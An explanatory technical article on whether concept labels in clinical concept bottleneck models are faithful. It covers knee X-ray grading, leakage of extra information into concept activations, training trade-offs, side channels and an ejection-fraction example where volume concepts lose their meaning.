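# Faithfulness of concept labels in clinical concept bottleneck models

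## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what makes its labels faithful?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its output in two stages. It first computes values for a short list of named findings, called *concepts*, from an input such as an X-ray. It then computes the diagnosis from those values alone. The number computed for one concept in one case is a *concept activation*, and the name of that number is the *concept label*. In training data, "concept label" can also mean the value that an annotator gave the finding. Most neural networks that classify medical images compute the diagnosis directly from pixels, so a clinician who disagrees with one has no intermediate finding to dispute.

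*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and form, but traces the idea to 2009 work on recognising faces and identifying animals. The literature has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80 per cent of the works it covers deal only with images.

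### A knee X-ray in two steps

Knee osteoarthritis is a convenient example because radiologists already grade it by named findings. They use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and look for joint space narrowing (a shrinking gap between the thigh bone and shin bone as cartilage wears away), osteophytes (bone spurs) and sclerosis (dense, whitened bone beneath the cartilage). *U2-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for ultrasound models, describes grade 2 as definite osteophytes and possible narrowing, and grade 4 as large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and definite deformity.

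Koh and colleagues built a model for this task from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that follows people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Their data held 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The first part of the model, the *concept encoder*, is an image network that turns the film into ten numbers: two for narrowing (inner and outer side of the joint), four for osteophytes and four for sclerosis (each side, each bone). The second part, the *label predictor*, is a small network that turns the ten numbers into a grade. With $x$ for the film, $g$ for the encoder and $f$ for the label predictor,

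$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x)).$$

The ten concepts leave out some findings on a radiologist's full list. Koh and colleagues dropped eight others, including cysts and bone attrition, because at least 95 per cent of the training data showed no sign of them, and no concept covers the "definite deformity" of grade 4. Some training labels are also uncertain. Except for joint space narrowing, the study's readers scored these findings only in participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for sclerosis can therefore mean that a reader found none or that nobody scored it. Entering zeros left most grade 0 films indistinguishable from grade 1 films on the concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, and the model's scale runs from 0 to 3.

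Suppose that $g$ returns 1.8 for narrowing on the inner side, 1.1 for osteophytes on the inner side of the thigh bone and values near zero for the other eight concepts, and that $f$ turns these into a grade of 1.9. A radiologist who recognises the apparent osteophyte as an artefact can replace the 1.1 with 0 and run $f$ again. This is called an *intervention*. It changes a number in the model and implies nothing about causes in the patient's body. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling might predict arthritis well, and so be useful to a model, without causing it.

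### Three ways to train it

The training data consist of films $x$, readers' concept values $c$ and grades $y$. One loss function, $L_{C_j}$, measures the gap between the activation for concept $j$ and the reader's value; another, $L_Y$, measures the gap between the predicted grade and the recorded one. Koh and colleagues compare three training procedures that use the same architecture but differ in what the label predictor learns from.

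*Independent training* fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $f$ learns from the readers' own values and receives no activations during training. The drawback is that in use it receives the encoder's estimates, which can differ from the values it was trained on, such as a narrowing score of 1.8 instead of 2.

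*Sequential training* fits $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's output:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

The label predictor $f$ can now adapt to the encoder's errors. If the encoder regularly underestimates spurs on the outer side, $f$ can give them more weight. The predictor also receives any other information in the activations, although the encoder was trained only to match the readers' values.

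*Joint training* fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

In joint training, errors in the predicted grade feed back into the encoder and change the activations. If a slightly higher narrowing value would improve the predicted grade, training pushes the value up, whether or not the knee joint is any narrower. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the readers' values. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, those values no longer constrain the activations, and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the knee task and $\lambda = 0.01$ for identifying bird species.

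Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the best task performance, independent training gives the best concept accuracy but somewhat worse task performance, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. This is too harsh on sequential training, which trains its encoder exactly as independent training does, so the two should have the same concept accuracy. On the knee films, it also matched joint training in grade error. Knab and colleagues find no dominant training strategy in the works they survey.

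### What passes through the bottleneck

For a yes-or-no concept such as "sclerosis present", the encoder computes a score that can be any real number, the *logit* $\ell$, and the logistic function converts it to a probability, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. A *hard bottleneck* passes only the yes or no to the label predictor. A *soft bottleneck* passes the probability or another continuous value, and a *logit bottleneck* is a soft bottleneck that passes the logit. If the encoder gives two knees sclerosis probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, a hard bottleneck passes the same value for both, and the probabilities themselves are nearly the same. The logits are 4.6 and 6.9, a difference that the label predictor can easily use. A clinician would call both knees sclerotic, so the extra resolution leaves room in the activation for *leakage*, which is information beyond the named concept that the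 label predictor can use.

The knee model of Koh and colleagues is soft because it passes on continuous estimates of graded findings, and most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues also use continuous activations. But the terminology varies somewhat. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, reserve "hard" for models that combine yes-or-no values with independent training, and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained ones. When a paper reports that hard models behave better, the reader has to check whether the yes-or-no values or the independent training explains the difference.

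The *concept embedding model*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, departs further from the original design. It computes two vectors for each concept, $v^+$ for its presence and $v^-$ for its absence, and blends them into $p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-$, where $p$ is the concept's predicted probability. The label predictor uses the blended vectors, which can hold much more information than a single number. Parisini and colleagues argue that the design favours accuracy over interpretability.

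A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* starts from a trained network. The developer freezes the network, adds a layer that maps its internal features to concepts, and trains a new predictor, often linear, to predict the label from those concepts. Task images rarely have concept annotations, so developers often train the added layer on a different, annotated image collection.

The other way around the shortage is to take concept labels from a *vision-language model*, a network trained on images paired with text. The model scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "narrowed joint space", and the developer uses that score in place of a radiologist's reading. This saves most of the annotation work, but the label's meaning then depends on how well the model matches radiological phrases to the findings they describe.

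### Two conditions for a faithful label

A concept label is faithful when its activation carries the named finding, and nothing else, into the output. Two conditions have to hold.

*Tracking* means that the activation changes with the named finding. For joint space narrowing, it rises when the joint space is narrower and does not change when the joint space is the same.

*Exclusivity* means that the output depends on the input only through the named findings. If two films show the same ten findings to the same degree, the model gives them the same grade, even if the films differ in other ways.

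The architecture does not guarantee either of these. The formula $\hat y = f(g(x))$ guarantees only that two films with the same *activations* get the same grade. This is a weaker guarantee because the activations are whatever $g$ learned to produce in training. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models that much of this literature cites, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify, and the warning fits concept bottlenecks well.

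Each condition can hold without the other. If a programming error swaps the names of the inner and outer osteophyte scores, the grade may still depend only on the ten findings, but two of the labels are false, so tracking fails. Conversely, an osteophyte activation could be high in knees with osteophytes and low in knees without them, while its second decimal place varies with the patient's age, which the encoder has estimated from bone texture. This activation tracks osteophytes well enough, but it lets age affect the grade.

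Moreau and colleagues give a nearly identical definition, which requires that the model detect the concepts properly and that the concept representations encode only their intended meaning. Their second condition applies to the representation, while exclusivity applies to the output. The output matters more for a clinical decision, because extra information in the representation cannot change a diagnosis if the label predictor ignores it.

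Exclusivity also differs from the design's assumption that, once the concepts are known, the image holds no further information about the label. Knab and colleagues write this assumption, which is about the disease itself, as $y \perp x \mid c$. For the knee it amounts to *concept completeness*, and the missing deformity concept gives a reason to doubt it. When the assumption fails, a faithful model loses some accuracy because it can't use the information the concepts leave out, while an unfaithful model may recover that accuracy through leakage.

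*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with numbers. The system measures narrowing, osteophytes and sclerosis, then grades the knee along two paths. The audit path uses only a vector of 50 measurements and reaches a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.63 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and large disagreements count most). The combined path, which is the one proposed for deployment, adds a direct encoding of the image and reaches 0.84. Setting all 50 measurements to zero lowered the combined path's kappa by only about 0.10, so most of its agreement with the recorded grades remained without any named finding. The measurements do matter in advanced disease, since removing the narrowing values cut the share of grade 4 knees that this path recognised from 88 per cent to none. But the combined path fails exclusivity by design. Irfan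 and colleagues claim that the system grounds every prediction in an auditable chain of findings, which fits only the audit path, and only loosely, because the 50 measurements include texture statistics and fractal dimensions that no radiologist would name.

No trained model will meet both conditions exactly, because every encoder makes errors, and those errors depend on the image. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree, which may differ between tasks and between regions of the input. In the knee, a sclerosis label might be faithful enough in late disease, where the sign is plain, but not in early disease.

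### Accuracy and plausibility are different properties

*Concept accuracy* is the match between activations and the annotators' labels. It is evidence of tracking, but it can mislead. For example, a sclerosis activation could match the radiologists' labels on nearly every test film by detecting a distinctive marker that the clinic with the most severe cases prints on its X-rays. Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy to judge whether interventions will work, but they caution that a skewed validation set can hide a spurious correlation.

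Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) shows that explanations from clinical language models, which have no concept bottleneck, can be plausible without being faithful. In one case, a model's explanation cited congenital dysmorphic features, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The dysmorphic features were plausible to cite but had no effect on the answer, while the other two drove it. Across the test cases, only 19.2 per cent of the symptoms that the models cited had a causal effect on the answer.

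A model can also diagnose accurately when its concept labels are unfaithful. Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. It could recommend the right treatment because its "tumour grade" activation encodes metastases, which no biopsy concept covers. In an extreme case from outside medicine, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept layer with meaningless random projections and still obtained competitive accuracy on bird photographs, everyday objects and synthetic images. With enough random projections, a label predictor can reconstruct the frozen network's original features and classify from those.

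### How papers use the word

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness, because such labels measure what people think the model should do. That advice cannot fully apply to concept bottleneck models. The explanation "the grade is high because the joint space is narrow" includes a claim about the X-ray, and checking that claim requires an outside standard for narrowness. This is part of why papers disagree about what "faithfulness" means, since some test the link between the image and the concept name, while others test the link between the concept's activation and the model's output.

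Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" to mean tracking alone. They call a concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on the population where the model will be used, so that each activation equals the expected value of the finding given the image, $\mathbb{E}[c_j \mid x]$. They state that this differs from definitions based on leakage. An activation can satisfy their definition even when its value comes from another finding. For example, on a blurred film where nobody can see sclerosis, the best estimate of sclerosis still goes up if the joint space is badly narrowed, because the two tend to occur together.

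Other papers focus on where in the image the evidence for a concept lies. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) counts a concept explanation as faithful if disturbing the relevant image regions changes the concept response correspondingly, and it finds that faithfulness varies by concept. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which works with medical images, similarly requires that a user be able to verify that a predicted concept rests on the correct visual evidence. Both criteria concern the encoder, and an activation that meets them may still carry information beyond the concept into the diagnosis.

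*Certified, Not Explained* (2026), whose image model groups its internal channels by radiologist-rated concepts, comes closer to exclusivity. Its guarantee covers what the model can depend on but expressly excludes plausibility. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "decision faithfulness" for a test of the label predictor. The test keeps only the concepts that contribute most and checks whether the prediction holds, then removes them and checks whether it gets worse. On bird photographs, the top five concepts alone preserved the full accuracy of 76.46 per cent. The test doesn't compare concept activations with the bird in the photograph, so shuffling all the concept names would not change its result.

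## How can a model hide other information in a named concept?

The extra information sits in the exact value of the activation. Take two women whose mammograms each show a breast mass with a spiculated margin, meaning that thin lines radiate from its edge. Spiculation often points to cancer, but some benign scars have it too. Suppose that one woman has cancer and the other a scar, that "spiculated margin" is the model's only concept, and that the encoder returns 0.99 for the cancer and 0.91 for the scar. A radiologist who inspects the concepts sees "spiculated margin present" for both women, which is correct. Now let the label predictor compute the probability of cancer as

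$$\hat y = \sigma\big(100\,(\hat c - 0.95)\big).$$

The model returns 98 per cent for the woman with cancer and 2 per cent for the woman with the scar. Both have the named finding, so the 0.08 gap between their scores for it must reflect something else. That may be a cluster of calcium specks beside the mass, which are not covered by any concept.

Joint training produces this gap without anyone programming it whenever the gap lowers the total loss. Suppose that half the spiculated masses in the training data are cancers and half are scars. If the encoder returns 0.99 for all of them, the label predictor's best option is to give each a 50 per cent chance of cancer. The average diagnosis loss is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the average concept loss, $-\ln \hat c$, is 0.01. If the encoder lowers its value for the scars to 0.91, the concept loss rises to 0.05, but the diagnosis loss falls to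 0.02 because the label predictor can now separate the two groups. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss drops from 0.70 to 0.07. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the worse fit to the radiologists' labels adds only about 0.0004 to the total.

In this example, the gap lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 16. Even then, the encoder could switch to 0.985 and 0.99, and a steeper label predictor could separate those values. It is therefore easier to narrow the gap with a heavier penalty than to eliminate it.

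The usual checks miss this, because both activations are above 0.5 and concept accuracy is therefore perfect. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, leakage means that the value 0.91 cannot be read as a 91 per cent chance of spiculation. When the radiologist confirms the finding by entering 1 for both women, the label predictor returns 99 per cent for each. The woman with the scar then gets a cancer diagnosis because the radiologist confirmed a finding that the model already had right.

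A model can also hide information in which of two concept activations is higher. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the encoder scores fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the label predictor can tell the species apart by which score is higher, even though both concepts are marked as present in both animals.

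### The first demonstrations

Two workshop-length papers from 2021 showed that trained models do hide other information in named concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, and the same $\lambda$ of 1, but gave each model one concept instead of ten. One concept carries little information about the grade, so the models should have predicted the grade much less accurately if only that concept had passed through the bottleneck. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the readers' own values for the same concept. The errors below are root mean square errors in the predicted grade.

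| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Readers' own values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model grades the knee nearly as well with one concept as with ten. With only one of the concepts, its error is 0.44, compared with 0.80 when the readers' values for that concept are used instead, so most of the information it uses to grade the knee cannot be the finding named on the label. This evidence comes from clinical images, but the model was deliberately given too few concepts, and a model with all ten would benefit less from leakage.

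Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which pixels in bird photographs influenced each concept. "Leg colour" did not depend on the leg in either the joint or the independent model, but the researchers doubted whether existing tracing methods suit concept bottleneck models.

They concluded that sequential and independent training behave much like the readers' values, since an encoder trained without the grades gains nothing by encoding them. Their figures differ slightly from this conclusion, as the sequential model had a lower error than the readers' values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09.

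A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage does not need joint training. They trained an encoder on images of handwritten digits to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they froze it and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true answer to both concepts was "no" for every image. The label predictor should therefore have scored 50 per cent, but it scored 69 per cent.

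A concept encoder separates "present" from "absent" with a boundary in the space of possible inputs, and its activation depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. If the concept is "is a 4", images of a 1 and a 0 are both labeled "absent", but they lie at different distances from the boundary, so the activation also contains some information about which digit is shown.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, showed how a named concept can hide other information, using a synthetic example with four clusters of points centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "in the upper half". The labels, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so each half holds one cluster of each label and the true concept is useless for predicting the label. But if the encoder applies the logistic function to the height, its activations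 at the four centres are 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a label predictor can learn which value goes with which label. Average accuracy was 86 per cent with soft activations and 50 per cent with yes-or-no values.

The same geometry means that a concept can be useful to a label predictor without having any meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random ones, each of which recorded only which side of a random plane an image fell on. Soft activations of 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was even with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent from the pixels. They warn that even if a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" strongly indicates Parkinson's disease, tremors and Parkinson's may not be strongly correlated in the data.

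Yes-or-no answers about the 100 random planes still gave 78 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues take this as a sign that hard concepts can carry more information than their designers intend. This differs from the mammogram problem because the *true* values of the concepts together reveal a good deal about the image. A long enough list of clinical findings could do the same.

### An experiment with two concepts

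Parisini and colleagues show leakage developing in a very simple synthetic dataset. Each input consists of seven numbers computed from hidden quantities, and the concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$ record whether two of those quantities are positive. The target is $y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$, so it is positive when at least one concept is present. They trained a hard model and two soft ones, and plotted the activation for $c_1$ across the test cases.

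In the hard model, the encoder's estimates for $c_1$ cluster near 0 and 1, as the true values do, with a small peak near 0.5 for cases where the encoder is unsure. In the soft model with $\lambda = 1$, the activation for $c_1$ also varies with $c_2$ and the target. Two cases that both lack $c_1$ tend to get different activations if only one of them has $c_2$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the activation is still labeled "concept 1" but is largely an early estimate of the target. It strongly predicts both the target and $c_2$, and its distribution looks more like the target's than like that of $c_1$.

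The two soft models differ only in $\lambda$, so comparing them isolates the effect of weaker concept supervision. The hard model differs from them in both training and activations. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hard model and the soft model with $\lambda = 1$ have essentially the same concept accuracy, although only the soft model leaks.

Leakage can help here because the encoder makes mistakes, even though $c_1$ and $c_2$ fully determine the target and a simple weighted sum can compute OR. If the encoder is unsure about $c_2$ in a case that lacks $c_1$, raising the activation for $c_1$ makes the correct positive answer more likely. Parisini and colleagues suggest that information about other concepts can correct the model's internal errors in this way. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty for a wrong value of $c_1$ is a hundredth of the penalty at $\lambda = 1$, so this correction adds little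 to the loss.

From this experiment they distinguish two types of leakage. Both definitions use *mutual information*, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$ and is zero when the two are independent. *Concepts-task leakage* means that an activation reveals more about the target than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat c_i;\, y) > I(c_i;\, y).$$

*Interconcept leakage* means that two activations reveal more about each other than the two true concepts do:

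$$I(\hat c_i;\, \hat c_j) > I(c_i;\, c_j).$$

Suppose that $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent and that each is present half the time. The target then has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the true value of $c_1$ removes 0.31 of them. If the activation for $c_1$ became a copy of the target, it would remove all 0.81, and the difference of 0.50 bits is concepts-task leakage. If the activation for $c_2$ also became a copy of the target, the two activations would share 0.81 bits, although the true concepts share none. Training a model to predict the target can thus cause both types of leakage at once.

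Only the excess counts as leakage. Narrowing and osteophytes often occur in the same knee, so even a faithful model's activations for them will be correlated. Parisini and colleagues' experiments included skin-lesion images, bird images and synthetic data. In these experiments, concepts-task leakage was generally the larger problem, judging by how closely scores based on these differences followed the damage to interventions.

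### Four causes

The OR experiment has already shown the effect of *weak concept supervision* (a low $\lambda$), and Havasi and colleagues report figures for larger models. On hospital records, they predicted an early warning score, which summarises how far a patient's vital signs are from normal. The data had no annotated concepts, so they generated labels such as "mild hypotension" synthetically, and the result is weak evidence about findings that clinicians annotate. As $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0.01, the share of cases in which the model got every concept right fell from 38.7 to 32.1 per cent, while accuracy on the score stayed at about 48 per cent. On bird photographs, the same change cut the share with every concept right from 47.7 to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy in identifying the species rose from 75.4 to 82.1 per cent.

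Parisini and colleagues find that leakage falls as $\lambda$ grows but stops falling before it reaches zero, at a level that depends on the type of model and the data. At values of about 10 and above, some of their models learned the task badly or began to leak more again. The digit experiment gives reason to expect some remaining leakage, since very large values of $\lambda$ bring joint training close to sequential training, which also leaks.

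That floor is higher for logits than for probabilities, because of *over-expressive activations*. An annotator's "present" or "absent" carries at most one bit, while the activation is a number with many decimal places, and training can use the extra places to encode other information about the input. Logits preserve differences between confident cases that probabilities compress. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this effect on synthetic data with three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 per cent accuracy. The encoder's activations reached 89.5 per cent when a logistic function limited them to the range from 0 to 1, and 95.9 per cent without that limit. The extra 15 to 21 points came from information about the inputs that the activations carried beyond the true concepts.

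Leakage can improve a model's predictions most when relevant concepts are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a synthetic task with three independent concepts, where the label is positive if at least two are present. They gave the model only two of the three. A predictor that used the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), while the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Either of the model's two concept activations alone could predict the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an activation without leaked information.

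Models also leak more when concepts are missing in skin lesion classification. Parisini and colleagues used magnified photographs of lesions, annotated with 18 visual features, to train models to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Removing eight features cut the accuracy attainable from the true feature values from 99.9 to 84 per cent. They compared models with complete and incomplete concepts on this dataset, the bird dataset and three synthetic ones, using three values of $\lambda$ for each. The models with incomplete concepts leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The missing concepts barely reduced task accuracy when $\lambda$ was low, because leakage made up for them, but accuracy fell when $\lambda$ was high.

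Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes that annotation is expensive and that developers can rarely tell in advance which concepts a task will need. He argues that some leakage is worth having when the list is incomplete.

Parisini and colleagues imagine a biopsy model that has no concept for metastases, so its "tumour grade" activation also encodes them. Grade measures how aggressive a tumour looks under the microscope, not whether it has spread. For example, a grade 2 tumour might get an activation of 1.9 when the cancer seems confined and 2.3 when it seems to have spread, and the label predictor might learn to recommend drugs that act on the whole body for values near 2.3.

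If a pathologist rounds 2.3 to 2, the grade stays the same, but the edit erases the model's only information about metastasis, and the recommendation may switch to surgery alone. Correcting a real error is no safer. If the encoder has wrongly given a confined grade 3 tumour a value of 1.9, entering 3 corrects the grade but also overwrites whatever 1.9 indicated about spread, and the new value may never have occurred in training with a confined tumour. In both cases the output changes for reasons unrelated to the clinical meaning of the correction, and the pathologist cannot see this. Parisini and colleagues therefore conclude that a clinician can neither supervise such a model meaningfully nor intervene on it safely.

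The remaining cause is a *misspecified label predictor*, one too simple to capture the real relation between the findings and the diagnosis. Developers often choose a linear predictor, which adds up weighted concepts, because people can read its weights. Consider a chest X-ray model with the concepts "fluid on the left" and "fluid on the right". Fluid on both sides often comes from heart failure, while fluid on one side leads doctors to look for infection or cancer. No weighted sum of these two yes-or-no values can pick out the one-sided cases, because if fluid on either side raises the score, fluid on both sides raises it further.

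The encoder can solve the problem by distorting the activations. For example, it could return 0.99 and 0.49 when fluid is on one side only, 0.55 twice when it is on both, and 0.01 twice when there is none. The sums are 1.48, 1.10 and 0.02, so a threshold at 1.3 separates one-sided fluid from everything else. Every activation is still on the correct side of 0.5. The label predictor's weights are easy to read, but the rule they describe works only because the activations no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

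Parisini and colleagues tested this cause on three synthetic datasets by making the target a more complicated function of the concepts while keeping the predictor linear. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons. The results for one dataset are hard to interpret. Its modified rule, as printed, amounts to "$c_3$ and at least one of $c_1$ and $c_2$", which a linear predictor can represent exactly, yet they report that a linear predictor trained on the true concepts reached only 68.7 per cent. There is less evidence for this cause than for missing concepts, and none of it is clinical, because a linear predictor trained on the true concepts was already almost perfect on the skin-lesion and bird datasets.

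### Concept vectors and side channels

Concept embedding models leave much more room for leakage. They represent each concept by blending a "presence" vector and an "absence" vector according to the concept's predicted probability $p$. The encoder computes both vectors from each patient's image, but the concept loss compares only $p$ with the annotator's label. As long as $p$ is right, the vectors can contain other information about the patient. Even when a radiologist sets $p$ to 1, the label predictor receives that patient's "presence" vector, which may contain a good guess at the diagnosis.

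Parisini and colleagues find that the task accuracy of these models rises with the amount of information about the target in the blended vectors and does not follow concept accuracy. They also cite a result from the paper that introduced the design, in which removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts left accuracy on bird photographs essentially unchanged. This suggests that the named findings are probably not driving the output. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the same criticism, relying largely on Parisini and colleagues' analysis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a synthetic benchmark, provides a small independent check. In a single training run, a concept embedding model scored about twice as high as a plain bottleneck on both types of leakage.

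Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in an ordinary model, but its effect here is mixed. When Parisini and colleagues raised $\lambda$, leakage in the probabilities fell while each concept's vector came to hold more information about the other concepts, so a developer who checked only the probabilities would think the model had improved.

Training can also distort how these models respond to corrections. Developers often replace $p$ with the annotator's value at random during training, so that the model learns to use interventions. The label predictor then sees the vector that matches the true value more often than the other, and training can put extra information about the target in that vector. A later correction improves the output partly because it selects the vector with this extra information. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage*. They found it in the bird dataset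 and one synthetic dataset, but not in the skin lesion dataset or the other two synthetic ones.

A *side channel* gives the label predictor a second input without changing the concept activations, so that $\hat y = f(\hat c, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is an unlabelled representation of the image. The combined path of Knee-xRAI is a clinical example. Developers add side channels because their concept lists are incomplete, and Havasi and colleagues propose, as a remedy for leakage, a version that can be switched off. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as a direct route for leakage. It isn't leakage in the narrower sense of information inside a concept activation, but exclusivity still fails.

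Adding a side channel for information the concepts leave out does not necessarily keep that information out of the named activations. In their three-concept task, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled third activation to the model that had only two concepts. The new activation did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the two named activations still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7, only slightly lower than before.

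Low leakage can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters*, a design called ECBM had almost no measurable leakage, with a concepts-task score of 0.002 compared with 0.052 for the plain bottleneck. Its concept activations carried little extra information because the model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, built a side channel into a model for skin lesions, chest CT scans, blood cells and retinal scans. Their motive was accuracy. On the skin lesions an ordinary network reached 99.1 per cent and a concept bottleneck without annotated concepts 93.6 per cent. Their model computes image features $h$, derives the concept activations as $W_c h$, and passes both to a final linear layer. If that layer applies weights $A$ to the features and $B$ to the concepts, the scores for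 the possible diagnoses are

$$A h + B\,W_c h = (A + B\,W_c)\,h.$$

A layer with weights $A + B W_c$ on the image features and zero on every concept gives exactly the same diagnoses. The concepts therefore cannot add anything that the final layer could not get from the image features, and a large weight on a concept does not show that the diagnosis needed it. Hu and colleagues add noise to the image and call the explanations faithful because the most important concepts stay stable. Those concepts could be stable even if the diagnosis made no use of the concepts.

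## Can a concept label be wrong when nothing is hidden in it?

A concept activation can also encode too little of the finding it is named for, or a different finding, even when the model has no extra information to use. Heart ultrasound is a clear example because the concepts are volumes and the output is computed from them by arithmetic.

### A ratio that loses its units

Cardiologists judge how well the heart pumps by its *ejection fraction*, the percentage of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. They calculate it from the end-diastolic volume $V_{ED}$, when the ventricle is fullest, and the end-systolic volume $V_{ES}$, when it has finished contracting:

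$$EF = 100\cdot\frac{V_{ED}-V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}.$$

A ventricle that holds 100 mL when full and 45 mL after contracting has an ejection fraction of 55 per cent. If both volumes are multiplied by the same positive number $\lambda$, it cancels:

$$100\cdot\frac{\lambda V_{ED}-\lambda V_{ES}}{\lambda V_{ED}} = EF.$$

Volumes of 200 and 90 mL therefore also give 55 per cent, as do 2 and 0.9 mL, although no adult heart has volumes that small. The volumes also matter because cardiologists use $V_{ED}$ to tell whether the ventricle is dilated.

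Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, state this generally. If a transformation $\tau$ of the concepts never changes the output, so that $f(\tau(c)) = f(c)$, then $c$ and $\tau(c)$ have the same loss, and training on the output alone cannot favor one over the other. They call the argument elementary, and their contribution is to use it to decide which concepts need their own labels.

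They tested it on EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of ultrasound videos from Stanford, with 7,460 studies for training and 1,276 for testing. A video network turns each clip into 16 volume estimates, one per short stretch of time. The formula above then computes the ejection fraction, using the largest estimate as $V_{ED}$ and the smallest as $V_{ES}$. The output depends on the video only through these two volumes. One model learned from the error in ejection fraction alone. The others also learned from the errors in both volumes in millilitres, multiplied by a weight $\mu$. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across the test studies and "error" is the mean absolute error.

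| | Spread of $V_{ES}$ / $V_{ED}$ (mL) | Error in $V_{ES}$ / $V_{ED}$ (mL) | Error in ejection fraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference volumes | 35.7 / 45.7 | – | – |
| Ejection fraction only | 0.1 / 0.1 | 43.0 / 89.8 | 6.9 |
| Volumes added, $\mu = 3$ | 19.6 / 22.5 | 16.0 / 25.8 | 7.3 |
| Volumes added, $\mu = 10$ | 17.9 / 22.5 | 16.6 / 26.5 | 7.7 |

Without volume labels, the model predicted an end-diastolic volume between 1.6 and 2.0 mL for every patient. The true average is 91.6 mL, so its error of 89.8 mL is about what it would get by always predicting zero.

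The activations have lost more than their unit. The loss is computed separately for each patient, so $\lambda$ can differ between patients, and the network could give every patient the same end-diastolic volume, which it nearly did. No conversion factor can recover the differences between patients, because multiplying the activations by 51 would give every patient about 92 mL.

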